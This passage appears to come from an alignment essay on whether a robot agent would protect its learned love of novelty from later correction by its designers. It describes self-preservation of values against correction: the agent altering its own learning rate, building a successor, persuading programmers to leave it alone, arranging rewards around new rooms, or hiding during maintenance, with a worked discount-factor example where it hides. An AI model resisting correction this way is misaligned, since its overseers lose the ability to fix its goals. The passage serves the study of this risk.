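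Turner sees some hope in this, because an agent that acquired good values early might protect them from later corruption. The same behavior would also protect leftover curiosity.

The most natural way for an agent to protect a desire is what Byrnes calls *deliberate incomplete exploration*, which means avoiding any experience that would change what it wants, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. This doesn't work for an agent that loves novelty, because novelty itself is the experience that would weaken the desire. If the agent avoided new rooms, it would give up the thing it wanted to keep enjoying, and if it rationed them, it would only spread the same losses over a longer time.

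To keep its learned value of novelty from being corrected, the agent would need a more direct method, such as changing its own learning rate, building a successor with different learning code, or persuading its programmers to leave it alone. It could also arrange for something rewarding to follow each new room, perhaps by saving its best deliveries for afterwards, so that novelty kept its value as a secondary reward.

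Whether the robot would try to avoid losing its interest in new rooms depends on how far ahead it looks and what else it wants. Suppose it expects to find one new room per step indefinitely, each worth 1 to it. Without that interest, it would spend the time on extra deliveries worth 0.6 per step. Avoiding the change, say by hiding on the day of its maintenance, would incur a one-time penalty of 5. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the new rooms are worth 10 in total and the extra deliveries 6, so the robot would lose 4 by accepting the change. That is less than the penalty for hiding, so it accepts. With γ at 0.99, the totals are 100 and 60, so it would lose 40 by accepting, and it hides. If the extra deliveries were worth 1.2 per step, it would welcome the change at either setting.

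A love of novelty could give the robot a slight reason to favour the change, because losing an old interest would be a new experience. But the robot could have that experience only once, and it would give up all later new experiences in exchange.

The timing makes this harder for the designers, because by the time the agent can do without the curiosity drive, it may also be able to understand what removing it would do. Byrnes notes that when an agent locks in its own desires, the result depends on which desires it acquired first, and under his proposal curiosity would be among the earliest.
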